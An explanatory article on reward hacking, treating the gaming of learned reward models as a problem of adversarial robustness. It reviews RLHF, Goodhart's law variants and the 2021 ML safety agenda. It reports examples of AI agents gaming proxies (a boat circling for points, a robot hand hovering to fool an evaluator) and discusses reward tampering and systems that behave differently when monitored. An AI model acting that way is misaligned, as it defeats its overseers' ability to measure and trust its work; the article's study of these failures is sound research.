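# Proxy gaming as a problem of adversarial robustness in learned objectives

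## What is a proxy objective, and what does it mean to game one?

Proxy gaming, or reward hacking, happens when an AI system raises the score its designers train it on without doing what they wanted that score to track. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen, so designers choose something they can measure as a proxy and train the system to increase it. This often works well, but sometimes the system learns behaviour that scores highly and is of no use to anybody.

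For modern language models, the measure is often itself a neural network trained on examples of human judgement. It is well documented that people who search for inputs that fool neural networks tend to find some. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) proposed treating proxy gaming as a case of this weakness.

### Objectives, proxies and optimizers

The *intended objective* is what the designers or users actually want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy objective* is a measurable score that stands in for it. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for outputs or behaviour with a high score. A well-known example is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, a reward function scores the action, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Writing twenty slogans and keeping the one that tested best is also an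 optimizer. *Proxy gaming* means raising the proxy score, intentionally or not, in ways that do not serve the intended objective.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives the standard example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained agent instead steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

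The researchers' assumption that a high score meant a good race was reasonable. Nearly every human who plays the game tries to finish the race, so among human players the two probably do go together. Reinforcement learning explored a much wider range of behaviour than human players do, and some of that behaviour earned a high score without being a good race.

The lagoon loop was a success if judged only as a search for points. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the block over. The fault lay in the reward, not the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues add that a weaker algorithm might never have found the trick, so small errors in a reward can matter more as optimizers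 improve.

People game proxies as well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts how French colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail in 1902, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. The usual summary is Goodhart's law, named for the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

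*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term "reward hacking" for cases where pursuing the proxy makes the system worse at the true objective. Under the broader definition, a system also games the proxy if it raises its score without changing its performance on the true objective.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

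The makers of CoastRunners wrote its scoring rule by hand. No such rule exists for most of what people want from a language model, so the common approach is to learn one from human judgements.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this could work at scale. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips, for which they had no formula. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. After about 900 choices, made in under an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently.

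A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from such choices to predict which output a judge would prefer, and it then serves as the proxy. For language models, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small final layer that converts its internal representation of a question and an answer into a single score, r (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

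Training begins with a *label process*, meaning whatever supplies the judgements: paid human raters, another AI model, or a fixed rule. It looks at two answers, a and b, to the same question and records which is better. The reward model scores both. The scores then give a predicted probability that the judge picks a:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The formula gives 50 percent when the two scores are equal, 73 percent when a is one point ahead, and 88 percent when a is two points ahead. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own.

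Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. Suppose a currently scores two points higher than b. If the judge picked a, the loss is about 0.13 and the scores hardly move. If the judge picked b, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes r(b) up and r(a) down roughly seven times as hard. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best predict the judge's choices. Judges also make mistakes, even on obvious pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time.

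### Turning the score into behaviour

Developers then train a *policy* to raise the score. The policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. For language models, Lambert describes the whole procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model. Finally, they repeat a loop in which the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because human judges are slow. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the learned score covered the rest.

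As of 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no reward model because a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Qualities such as tone and helpfulness can't be checked this way, so developers usually still rely on a learned score.

*Best-of-n sampling* is a simpler optimizer. The policy writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy itself doesn't change. The search is mild when n is 4, but when n is 1,000 it reaches answers that the policy rarely produces, and that would therefore rarely have appeared in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

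To compare optimizers, researchers need to measure how far each has moved the outputs from where they began. They usually use *KL divergence* (named for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it). If π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y, and π₀(y) the probability under the starting policy, the KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over the answers that the trained policy writes. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. If a policy starts out giving each of two answers half the time and training shifts it to 90 percent and 10 percent, the divergence is about 0.37. If a policy starts at 99 percent and 1 percent and moves to an even split, the divergence is about 1.61, because half its answers are now ones that the starting policy gave only 1 percent of the time.

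According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations also use the KL divergence to limit how far the policy moves from its starting behavior. They subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so the policy gets less reward for answers far from that behavior.

Developers restrain optimization because of *overoptimization*, which means optimizing a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to get worse. During training, the reward model's score keeps rising, while real quality rises for a while, then peaks and declines. Detecting the decline requires some measure of real quality, and human judgement is expensive to collect at every step. Experimenters therefore often use a *gold reward model*, a fixed model that stands in for human judgement. It labels the comparisons used to train a separate reward model, which serves as the proxy. The gold model then scores whatever the optimizer produces,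 so experimenters can see exactly where the two scores diverge. However, the measure of real quality in such an experiment is itself a neural network.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An *adversarial example* is an input constructed to make a model err. For example, an attacker might start with a photograph of a school bus that a network labels correctly. With a copy of the network, the attacker can compute, for each colour value of each pixel, whether raising or lowering it slightly would make the answer "bus" less probable. A small colour picture, 224 pixels square, has about 150,000 such values. If the attacker changes all of them in the harmful direction, each by an amount too small to see, the effects can add up until the network confidently labels the picture an ostrich, though a person still sees a bus.

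Much of the research is limited to this setting, in which the attacker may change the input only slightly. Hendrycks and Carlini recommend a wider view in their agenda. Malware writers have no reason to make a program resemble an innocent one if the detector lets it through, and pirates may alter an image more than slightly to get past a copyright filter.

*Adversarial training* is the obvious defence. Developers search for altered pictures that fool the network, train it on them with the correct labels, and then attack the updated network again, since the old attacks may no longer work and new ones may. They already know the correct label for each altered picture, because a bus with faint noise on it is still a bus. For a reward model given an unfamiliar answer, somebody has to judge the answer before the developers can correct its score.

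An *adversarially robust proxy* is a proxy whose scores stay accurate on inputs that an optimizer selects for high scores. Before the 2021 agenda, Clark and Amodei warned in the boat-race post that adversarial examples in a learned reward could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that don't correspond to any sensible goal.

### Where the gap can open

Several steps separate what people want from what a trained system does, and the proxy can fail at more than one of them.

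A reward model can learn the wrong objective from correct labels. Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their method in which all the comparisons came from the start of training, when the agent still played badly. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on without end. The labels were correct, since in these runs a program generated them from the game's actual score. But the reward model had learned only part of that score from the early clips, and optimizing that part led the agent to play in ways the clips had not covered.

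The labels can also miss the intended objective. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball while a human evaluator watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, and the evaluator approved because this looked like a grasp. A reward model that predicted this evaluator perfectly would still have given hovering a high score. Something similar can happen with chatbots when, as Lambert notes, the comparisons give too much weight to answers that sound supportive or confident and too little to accurate ones. A gap between the intended objective and the objective or labels that the designers supplied is called *misspecification*.

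Finally, the system can interfere with how it is scored. The boat in CoastRunners earned its points under the game's rules, which it could not change. Designers often assume that a system cannot affect its own scoring, which is reasonable in a sealed simulation. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that in the real world, reward functions are stored on computers and preferences exist in people's heads, so a system may be able to change both. They imagine a traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users. It could give good directions, or it could score just as well by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. At the extreme, an advanced system could take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward. They call such interference *reward tampering*.

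The robot hand example falls somewhere between the last two cases. Krakovna and colleagues class it under inaccurate human feedback, and the evaluator did misjudge a clip, but the clip was misleading because of where the hand had moved.

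## What did the machine learning safety agenda propose?

Like an image classifier, a reward model that has learned the wrong objective from correct labels is a network with errors that something is going to find. Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt, also of Berkeley, built their 2021 proposal on this resemblance. They divided the work they wanted done into four areas. Robustness research would help systems withstand hazards, monitoring would detect hazards, alignment would give systems objectives that reflect human values, and "systemic safety" would deal with a system's surroundings, such as the security of the computers it runs on.

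The agenda placed adversarial examples under robustness and proxy gaming under alignment. Its proposal to make proxies adversarially robust connects the two topics in three sentences at the bottom of the ninth page.

### The argument in steps

The three sentences amount to this:

1. A neural network defines a learned utility function. It takes in an outcome or an answer and gives out a number for how good it is.
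2. Some other agent, perhaps another neural network, has the task of making that number as high as possible.
3. The agent therefore gains by finding and exploiting any errors in the function, much as an attacker does with an adversarial example.
4. So researchers should try to make learned reward functions adversarially robust, and should regularly test them for loopholes.

A reward model is one such learned utility function, and networks of this sort already existed in 2021. AIhub's *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021), a short summary of the agenda, shows a model's pleasantness values and warns that such models still make many mistakes and can handle only simple inputs.

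The argument is that an optimizer will exploit those mistakes. Suppose a reward model gives a sound answer the 7 points it deserves, but gives a confident, wrong answer 8 points when it deserves 2. If the wrong answer is rare, a user who sees one answer at random will hardly ever see it. An optimizer that has found it will choose it every time because it has the higher score. Scores that are too low do less harm. If the model gives 3 points to an answer worth 9, the optimizer passes over a good answer, but that isn't gaming.

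In the workshop talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) used snow added to photographs to illustrate the difference between random and adversarial changes. A classifier sometimes still labels a photograph correctly when researchers add random snow, but it can fail badly when they search for the snow pattern that causes the most trouble. He called a policy that optimizes a proxy "functionally adversarial" to it, meaning that the policy puts the same pressure on the proxy as an attacker would, but without any intent to deceive.

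The 2021 paper supports its argument with examples rather than experiments or theorems: a story about a governor of Delhi who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them, students who take easier courses to protect their grades, academics who chase citation counts at the expense of their research, and the CoastRunners boat. All of these involve fixed measures that people wrote down, not learned networks. They show that people and agents game measures, but only the comparison with adversarial examples supports the claim that a *learned* measure fails the way a fooled image classifier does. The proposed remedy also covers only part of the problem, because fixed measures such as the cobra bounty can't be retrained.

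### Why small pixel changes were too narrow a test

Researchers usually limit an attacker's changes with an ℓp constraint. In one common version, each colour value in an image may change by at most a few steps out of 255. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that simplified problems help a field to make progress, but they warned against concentrating on any one of them. They wanted work on attacks that people can see and on attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand.

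The case for this wider view is particularly strong for proxies. A policy in training can write any answer, with no original photograph that it must stay close to. A KL penalty discourages unusual answers but doesn't rule them out. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to assessing how research bears on existential risk, drops the old assumptions that the optimizer keeps to small distortions and that a person is on hand to notice when an input looks wrong.

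The 2021 paper also considered attackers who can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but can't see its internals. This describes reinforcement learning against a reward model fairly well, since the policy learns only from scores. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a practical defence might be possible if such an attacker gets few or no queries. But a policy in training gets a score for nearly every answer it writes, so their suggestion probably doesn't apply to reward models.

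Some of the agenda's other defences would carry over more easily. A reward model could report low confidence on inputs unlike anything in its training data, or keep learning while the optimizer runs.

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote, gave a reason to study attacks on images even if the real concern is a policy that writes text. An attacker can adjust an image smoothly, which makes gradient-based search very powerful, whereas attacks on text were weaker. Images were therefore the best setting in which defenders could study a strong optimizer. The post also noted the objection that little knowledge had so far passed between the two fields. The gap in attack strength was already closing by 2023, when Hendrycks described in a talk gradient-based attacks that reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy from very high to very low.

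### What stood beside the proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues called progress in both robustness and monitoring "key" to mitigating proxy gaming, and they discussed monitoring at greater length.

The agenda's main example here was human approval. A person may approve of a false statement because it is convincing, so an agent that seeks approval can gain by deceiving people, even without malice. The agenda also mentions simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while a monitor was watching and behaved differently afterwards, and Volkswagen's cars, which the company designed to get past emissions checks. The hope was that anomaly detectors, which flag behaviour unlike what came before, could reveal deception and help operators decide when to stop an agent. Other systems might check claims that a person could not verify in a reasonable time. These measures leave the proxy as it is and try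 to catch an agent gaming it. According to the agenda, though, detectors for large images still couldn't reliably recognise random noise as anomalous if they hadn't seen that noise before.

The agenda's alignment chapter also proposed work on *value learning*, which means building better approximations of what people care about. Companies can easily measure clicks and watch time, but both leave out wellbeing and may work against it. The agenda suggested modelling what people find pleasant, teaching models the law so that they understand justice, and learning what different stakeholders want. A robust predictor of watch time would still predict only watch time, so value learning has to supply a better objective.

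The agenda also discussed *value clarification*, in the same subsection as proxy gaming. It argued that events can expose faults in proxies, as optimizers do. For example, views have changed on whether researchers may infect volunteers for science, and people may soon have to decide what to think if many of them spend most of their time talking to chatbots. A proxy that captured people's values well in one decade could be wrong in the next. The agenda called for systems that can reason about values at an expert level, and suggested starting with philosophy olympiad problems. More ambitiously, such systems might work out what people would endorse after weighing their competing values. They could also look for flaws in proxies that people state in words, much like the loophole testing that the agenda proposed for learned proxies.

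### Why the paper was written for mainstream researchers

Hendrycks explained in a comment for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors wrote the paper for the machine learning community at large. He thought that over a third of machine learning researchers should work on safety, and that the field needed thousands of people, more than the small effective altruism community, which had hosted much of the discussion until then, could supply. The paper therefore avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he called a nonstarter for most academics, and either left existential risk implicit or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". He preferred to attract researchers with interesting problems rather than alignment philosophy.

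In the same comment, he said how each of the paper's problems related to existential risk. He wrote that adversarial robustness "is needed for proxy gaming" and described the relevance of proxy gaming itself only as "Obvious."

Many researchers already worked on adversarial examples, while very few studied what happens when a strong optimizer maximizes a learned reward, which helps explain the form of the proposal. If gaming a reward model is a kind of adversarial attack, the larger group can start on the problem without first accepting unfamiliar views about future AI. That was a good reason to publicise the comparison, but it isn't evidence that the comparison is correct.

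### How the claim developed

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika were writing for readers who already took existential risk seriously, so they could be more direct. They describe a future in which one AI system encodes a proxy for human values and another tries to earn a high score from it. If the proxy isn't robust, the second system could exploit its weaknesses. They also make a point that the 2021 paper lacks: if gaming becomes difficult enough, the optimizer "can be impelled to optimize the objective correctly". On this argument, the optimizer takes whichever route to a high score is easiest, so the designer has to make optimizing correctly easier than gaming.

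The argument fits the paper's general strategy, which borrows from military and information security. Removing each vulnerability makes an attack harder, and so less likely and less potent. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this more realistic than looking for perfect solutions, because nobody can eliminate risk entirely.

The agenda's appendix contains the strongest claim in any of these texts. It says that a human value function should be as robust as possible "so that it becomes safer to optimize", and that a fully robust one "should be safe to optimize". The second statement is best read as describing an ideal, because the paper treats the fully robust function as hypothetical and says that no real system reaches total reliability.

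The same paper lists *proxy misspecification* separately, as one of eight speculative hazards alongside deception, power-seeking and others. The concern is that goal-directed systems need measurable objectives and will by default pursue simplified versions of human values. The paper recommends different research for this hazard, proposing that models be taught to represent goods such as friendship, autonomy and knowledge, and to act on moral principles. It also proposes that value proxies express uncertainty where moral theories disagree, so that an optimizer is less likely to pursue a doubtful end to the extreme. The two categories still overlap, because the paper's short definition of misspecification refers to systems that "over-optimize and game faulty objectives", which covers much of what robustness was supposed to prevent.

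*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* repeats the argument for robust proxies and rates adversarial robustness on a scale of one to three dots. It gets three for importance, two for tractability and only one for neglectedness, because many people already work on it. The post also lists criticisms that it doesn't necessarily endorse. One is that most research still dealt with narrow changes to images. Another is that adversarial training sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a robust proxy might be a worse proxy in everyday use. A third is that two intelligent systems that can reason about each other may collude, in which case hardening one against the other achieves nothing.

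According to the post, general progress in AI "barely" helps adversarial robustness. If that is right, developers can't expect larger reward models alone to fix the weakness, which strengthens the case for the proposal. But the post gives no measurement for the claim, and a later paper that Hendrycks co-wrote gives reason for caution. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored dozens of models on tests of general ability and checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with the results. Two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences correlated closely, at 79 and 62 percent. The paper also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of general ability. A claim that robustness is independent therefore needs testing, particularly for reward models.

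In 2023 the idea widened from reward functions to overseers of every kind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, puts the robustness of "proxy models" first in its list of technical research on controlling AI. It argues that because AIs increasingly provide the oversight, a trained system may learn to exploit defects in its supervisor. It adds that AI systems may eventually game the oversight schemes and metrics that developers rely on, so developers also need ways to detect this.

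Hendrycks described the same two approaches in his talk that year. Developers can reduce the proxy's vulnerabilities, or they can catch gaming as early as possible and send the case to a person or switch the agent to a cautious fallback policy. He distrusted the search for a "silver bullet", and in discussing overall risk he said that competitive pressure between developers probably mattered more than the hazards of the agents themselves. He also said that language model researchers could already measure proxy gaming with a gold reward model.

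The 2021 paper placed proxy gaming under alignment, but his textbook, the AI Safety Book, covers proxies and Goodhart's law in its *Robustness* section, alongside adversarial examples. One review question is about AI evaluators that other systems may attack or game. The answer to another, however, describes the harm proxies cause when they fail to capture values people care about. This is misspecification, which the 2022 paper had listed as a separate hazard. A student could easily conclude that making a network harder to fool would also correct a badly chosen goal.

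*CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of reward gaming in AI agents, still cites the agenda in its account of how brittle proxies became a concrete safety concern.

### Two readings of the proposal

On a modest reading, the proposal is that robustness *reduces* gaming. If one reward model has fewer exploitable errors than another, the same optimizer should do less damage to the intended objective when it trains against the better one. Most of the agenda's wording supports this reading. The 2021 text refers to mitigating proxy gaming, the 2022 text refers to giving optimizers "a harder time", and in his talk Hendrycks expected "less of these undesirable behaviors" from a more robust proxy. Researchers can test the claim by training a robust and an ordinary reward model on the same labels, optimizing equally hard against both, and scoring the results with a better judge.

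The ambitious reading is that a robust proxy is safe to optimize, however strong the optimizer. This reading rests mainly on the one sentence about a fully robust human value function, and it depends heavily on what the function's scores are supposed to match. If they match what people really value on every input an optimizer could find, optimizing the function is safe almost by definition. If they match only what human raters would have said, the conclusion also requires that the raters be right.

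A simple calculation shows how much the readings differ. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines," where a system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99.9 percent reliability is three nines. Suppose a reward model has three nines on ordinary answers, and the one answer in a thousand it gets wrong scores higher than every good answer. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 will then pick a bad answer about 63 percent of the time. With six nines, the rate falls to 0.1 percent, which is the worthwhile improvement expected under the modest reading. But if the optimizer draws a million answers, the rate returns to about 63 percent.

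One argument, which falls between the two readings, is that a proxy doesn't have to be perfect, only harder to game than the task is to do properly. Such a proxy could be enough for a given optimizer on a given task, but this has to be checked again whenever the optimizer improves. That may be the best reason for the word "regularly" in the 2021 proposal.

Passing such tests supports the modest reading but cannot establish the ambitious one, because loopholes may exist that the search didn't find. The 2021 paper mentions certification, which means proving mathematically that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. But existing proofs mostly cover small changes to a known input, and a policy that can write anything is not limited to such changes.

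## Is optimizing a learned proxy the same as attacking it?

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that an agent maximizing a learned score gains by exploiting the score's errors, as an attacker does, but they never wrote the two problems out side by side. Written as formulas, the problems are closely related but have different objectives, and this difference affects which guarantees carry over from one to the other.

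### The two problems as formulas

Let x be a picture, c its correct label and δ a change to its pixels. An attacker on a classifier f solves this problem:

maximize over δ: loss(f(x + δ), c), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ s

The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and s is the largest change the attacker may make. A policy in RLHF solves a different one:

maximize over π: E_π[P(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

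Here P(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, E_π is the average over answers that the policy π writes, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Error doesn't appear in this formula, but it is hidden inside P. Let G(y) be the *label score*, meaning the score that the label process would give to y, and let X(y) = P(y) − G(y) be the reward model's error. The policy is then maximizing

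E_π[G(y)] + E_π[X(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy maximizes the sum of true quality and the reward model's error, X, whereas an attacker would maximize X alone. The policy therefore exploits an error only when doing so raises the sum more than good work does.

In the earlier example, a confident, wrong answer gets 8 points when it deserves 2, and so beats a sound answer worth 7. Suppose the same reward model also gives 7.5 to a page of gibberish that deserves nothing. The attacker picks the gibberish, where the error is largest, while the policy picks the wrong answer because it has the highest score. If we add an excellent answer that deserves 9 points and gets 9, the policy switches to it even though both errors remain, but the attacker still picks the gibberish. This is why Hendrycks and Mazeika could hope that an optimizer would do the task properly once gaming became hard enough. It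 also means that a reward model can fail an attacker's test and still be adequate for training.

| | Attack on a classifier | Policy trained on a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What the search seeks | The largest error | The highest score, with error as a by-product |
| Limit on the search | Hard: the change to the picture may not exceed s | Soft: a high enough score outweighs the KL penalty |
| Who knows the right answer | Attacker and defender, because the original label still applies | Nobody, until the label process judges the new answer |
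| Aimed at errors or incidental | Aimed, often using the network's own gradients | Incidental, but training reinforces any error that pays |

Under the soft limit, the policy that solves the penalized problem gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(P(y)/β), so every β points of extra score multiply an answer's odds by about 2.7. If β is 1 and an answer starts with odds of a million to one against it, a lead of 13.8 points over the other answers makes it as likely as all of them together. The image attacker, by contrast, cannot exceed s, however high the score.

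### What a bound on the error would guarantee

Suppose the reward model's error is at most ε, in either direction, on every answer the optimizer can reach. Let y_P be the reachable answer with the highest proxy score and y_G the one with the highest label score. By definition P(y_P) ≥ P(y_G). Writing each P as G + X and rearranging gives

G(y_G) − G(y_P) ≤ X(y_P) − X(y_G) ≤ 2ε

The optimizer's choice has a label score at most 2ε below that of the best reachable answer, no matter how hard it searches. If ε is half a point, the gap is at most one point, and under the Bradley–Terry model a judge would prefer the best answer to the chosen one at most 73 percent of the time. With a KL penalty, the same steps bound the loss in penalized label score by 2ε.

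In the middle of the inequality, X(y_P) is how much the reward model overrates the winner, and −X(y_G) is how much it underrates the best answer. Any answer could win if the model overrated it enough, so overrating has to be small for every answer. Underrating matters only for the best answers.

This bound is an exact version of the agenda's ambitious reading, and its conditions are hard to meet. A language model gives some probability to almost any string of text, so a policy could in principle reach almost any string, and the reward model's error would have to be small on all of them. The bound also applies to label scores. If the labels themselves miss the intended objective by up to η, the possible loss on that objective becomes 2ε + 2η, and hardening the reward model reduces only the 2ε term.

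### Why a small average error is not enough

Training a reward model reduces its average loss on a set of comparisons, which is a much weaker achievement. In the earlier case, the reward model is wrong about one answer in a million. If it overrates that answer by 100 points and scores everything else perfectly, its average error is 0.0001 points. A training set of 100,000 comparisons holds 200,000 answers, so it has only about an 18 percent chance of including the overrated answer. A test set of 10,000 further comparisons would miss that answer about 98 percent of the time, and the reward model would then get a perfect score.

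But best-of-1,000,000 sampling picks such an answer about 63 percent of the time, so the average error on the *chosen* answer is about 63 points.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy as log n − (n − 1)/n nats, where log is the natural logarithm. If u is the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score below an answer y, best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of y by n · uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives the formula, provided no two answers tie.

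| n | KL cost (nats) | Chance of picking the one-in-a-million answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.0004% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 5.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63% |

The largest n that Gao and colleagues tried was 60,000.

KL divergence alone is a poor guide to how exposed an optimizer is to such errors. Best-of-6 sampling has a KL divergence of about 0.96 nats and picks the overrated answer six times in a million. A policy with the same divergence, all of it from favouring that answer, could write it about 9 percent of the time. Best-of-n spreads its divergence over everything that scores well, while a policy can concentrate it on one answer. Gao and colleagues likewise warn against using KL to compare different optimizers, since a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. The 9 percent is an upper limit rather than a prediction, because a policy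 in training has to find the overrated answer by chance before it can concentrate on it.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

So far we have treated the error X as a single quantity, but a proxy can diverge from its goal for different reasons. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a metric. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants of the law.

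*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. Suppose true quality varies between answers with variance 1, and the proxy adds independent noise with variance 0.25, both normally distributed around zero. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected true quality is the proxy score times 1/(1 + 0.25), or 3.2 for a proxy score of 4. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

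*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because you can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount each score. Discounting corrects the forecast, but it can change which answer the optimizer picks only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, if quality and noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, an answer that scores 5 has an expected quality of 2.5, which is worse than an answer that scores 4 with no noise. A reward model that also estimated the reliability of each score could be used to make this correction.

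Under these assumptions, more optimization still increases true reward, but by less than it increases the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that when true reward starts to fall, this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

*Extremal* Goodhart can make the true value fall while the proxy keeps rising. Suppose the true value of an answer with L words is L − L²/400, while the proxy is simply L. Among answers of up to 40 words, the proxy ranks every pair correctly because the true value also rises with length, reaching 36 at 40 words. The true value peaks at 100 when the answer has 200 words, then falls to zero at 400 words and −300 at 600, while the proxy continues to rise.

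Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. The squared term was too small to notice in the data, and selection moved to where it dominates. They say the same result can come from a *change in regime*, where the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind often arrives with little warning.

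*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they change the wind. A chatbot's informative answers might tend to be long, so a reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like the regressional variant in their experiments.

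*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's cases, the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and acts so that selecting on that metric benefits the agent. Gao and colleagues describe this variant as one in which the policy "actively manipulates the proxy", and they thought the models in their study were too weak to do this.

An optimizer can be adversarial in the 2021 agenda's sense without any intent to deceive. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, its gaming is mostly extremal Goodhart rather than adversarial Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues also classify a reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers as extremal. The distinction is imperfect, since Manheim and Garrabrant classify the cobra bounty, one of the agenda's examples, as adversarial. They also include in that category a case where the regulator's incentive shapes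 the agent's goal and the agent's own search then produces extremal effects, which nearly describes RLHF. But the agenda's remedy, correct scores on the answers an optimizer reaches, addresses extremal Goodhart and does little against an agent that can alter the scoring itself.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

The 2ε bound allows a small loss. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy allows no loss. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never make the true reward worse.

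Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner, so the proxy is hackable. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no fixed choice of rooms produces such a conflict, but the proxy becomes hackable if the robot may also choose at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning all three rooms 40 percent of the time and none otherwise scores 0.8 and is worth 1.2.

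Theorem 1 in their paper generalizes this to finite *Markov decision processes*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves among a limited set of states and its reward depends only on the current state and action. If the set of allowed policies contains an *open set*, roughly one with room to vary every action probability a little, then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them ranks all the policies equal. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so policies of equal reward lie on flat surfaces. Unless the two functions' surfaces are parallel, moving in some direction raises one reward and lowers the other. The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are allowed, because those sets also contain open sets.

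Theorem 2 covers finite sets of policies, such as the robot's fixed choices of rooms. If at least two of the policies behave differently, then for every reward function there is another that is unhackable with it, ranks the policies differently and isn't constant. Language models sample their words at random, so the first theorem is the relevant one.

Unhackability is a very high standard, as an example with three answers shows. Suppose their label scores are 0, 1 and 3 and their proxy scores are 0, 2 and 3. The proxy ranks every answer correctly. But it is still hackable, because always giving the middle answer scores higher on the proxy than tossing a coin between the worst and best answers (2 versus 1.5), but lower on the label (1 versus 1.5). An optimizer that fully maximized this proxy would still choose the best answer.

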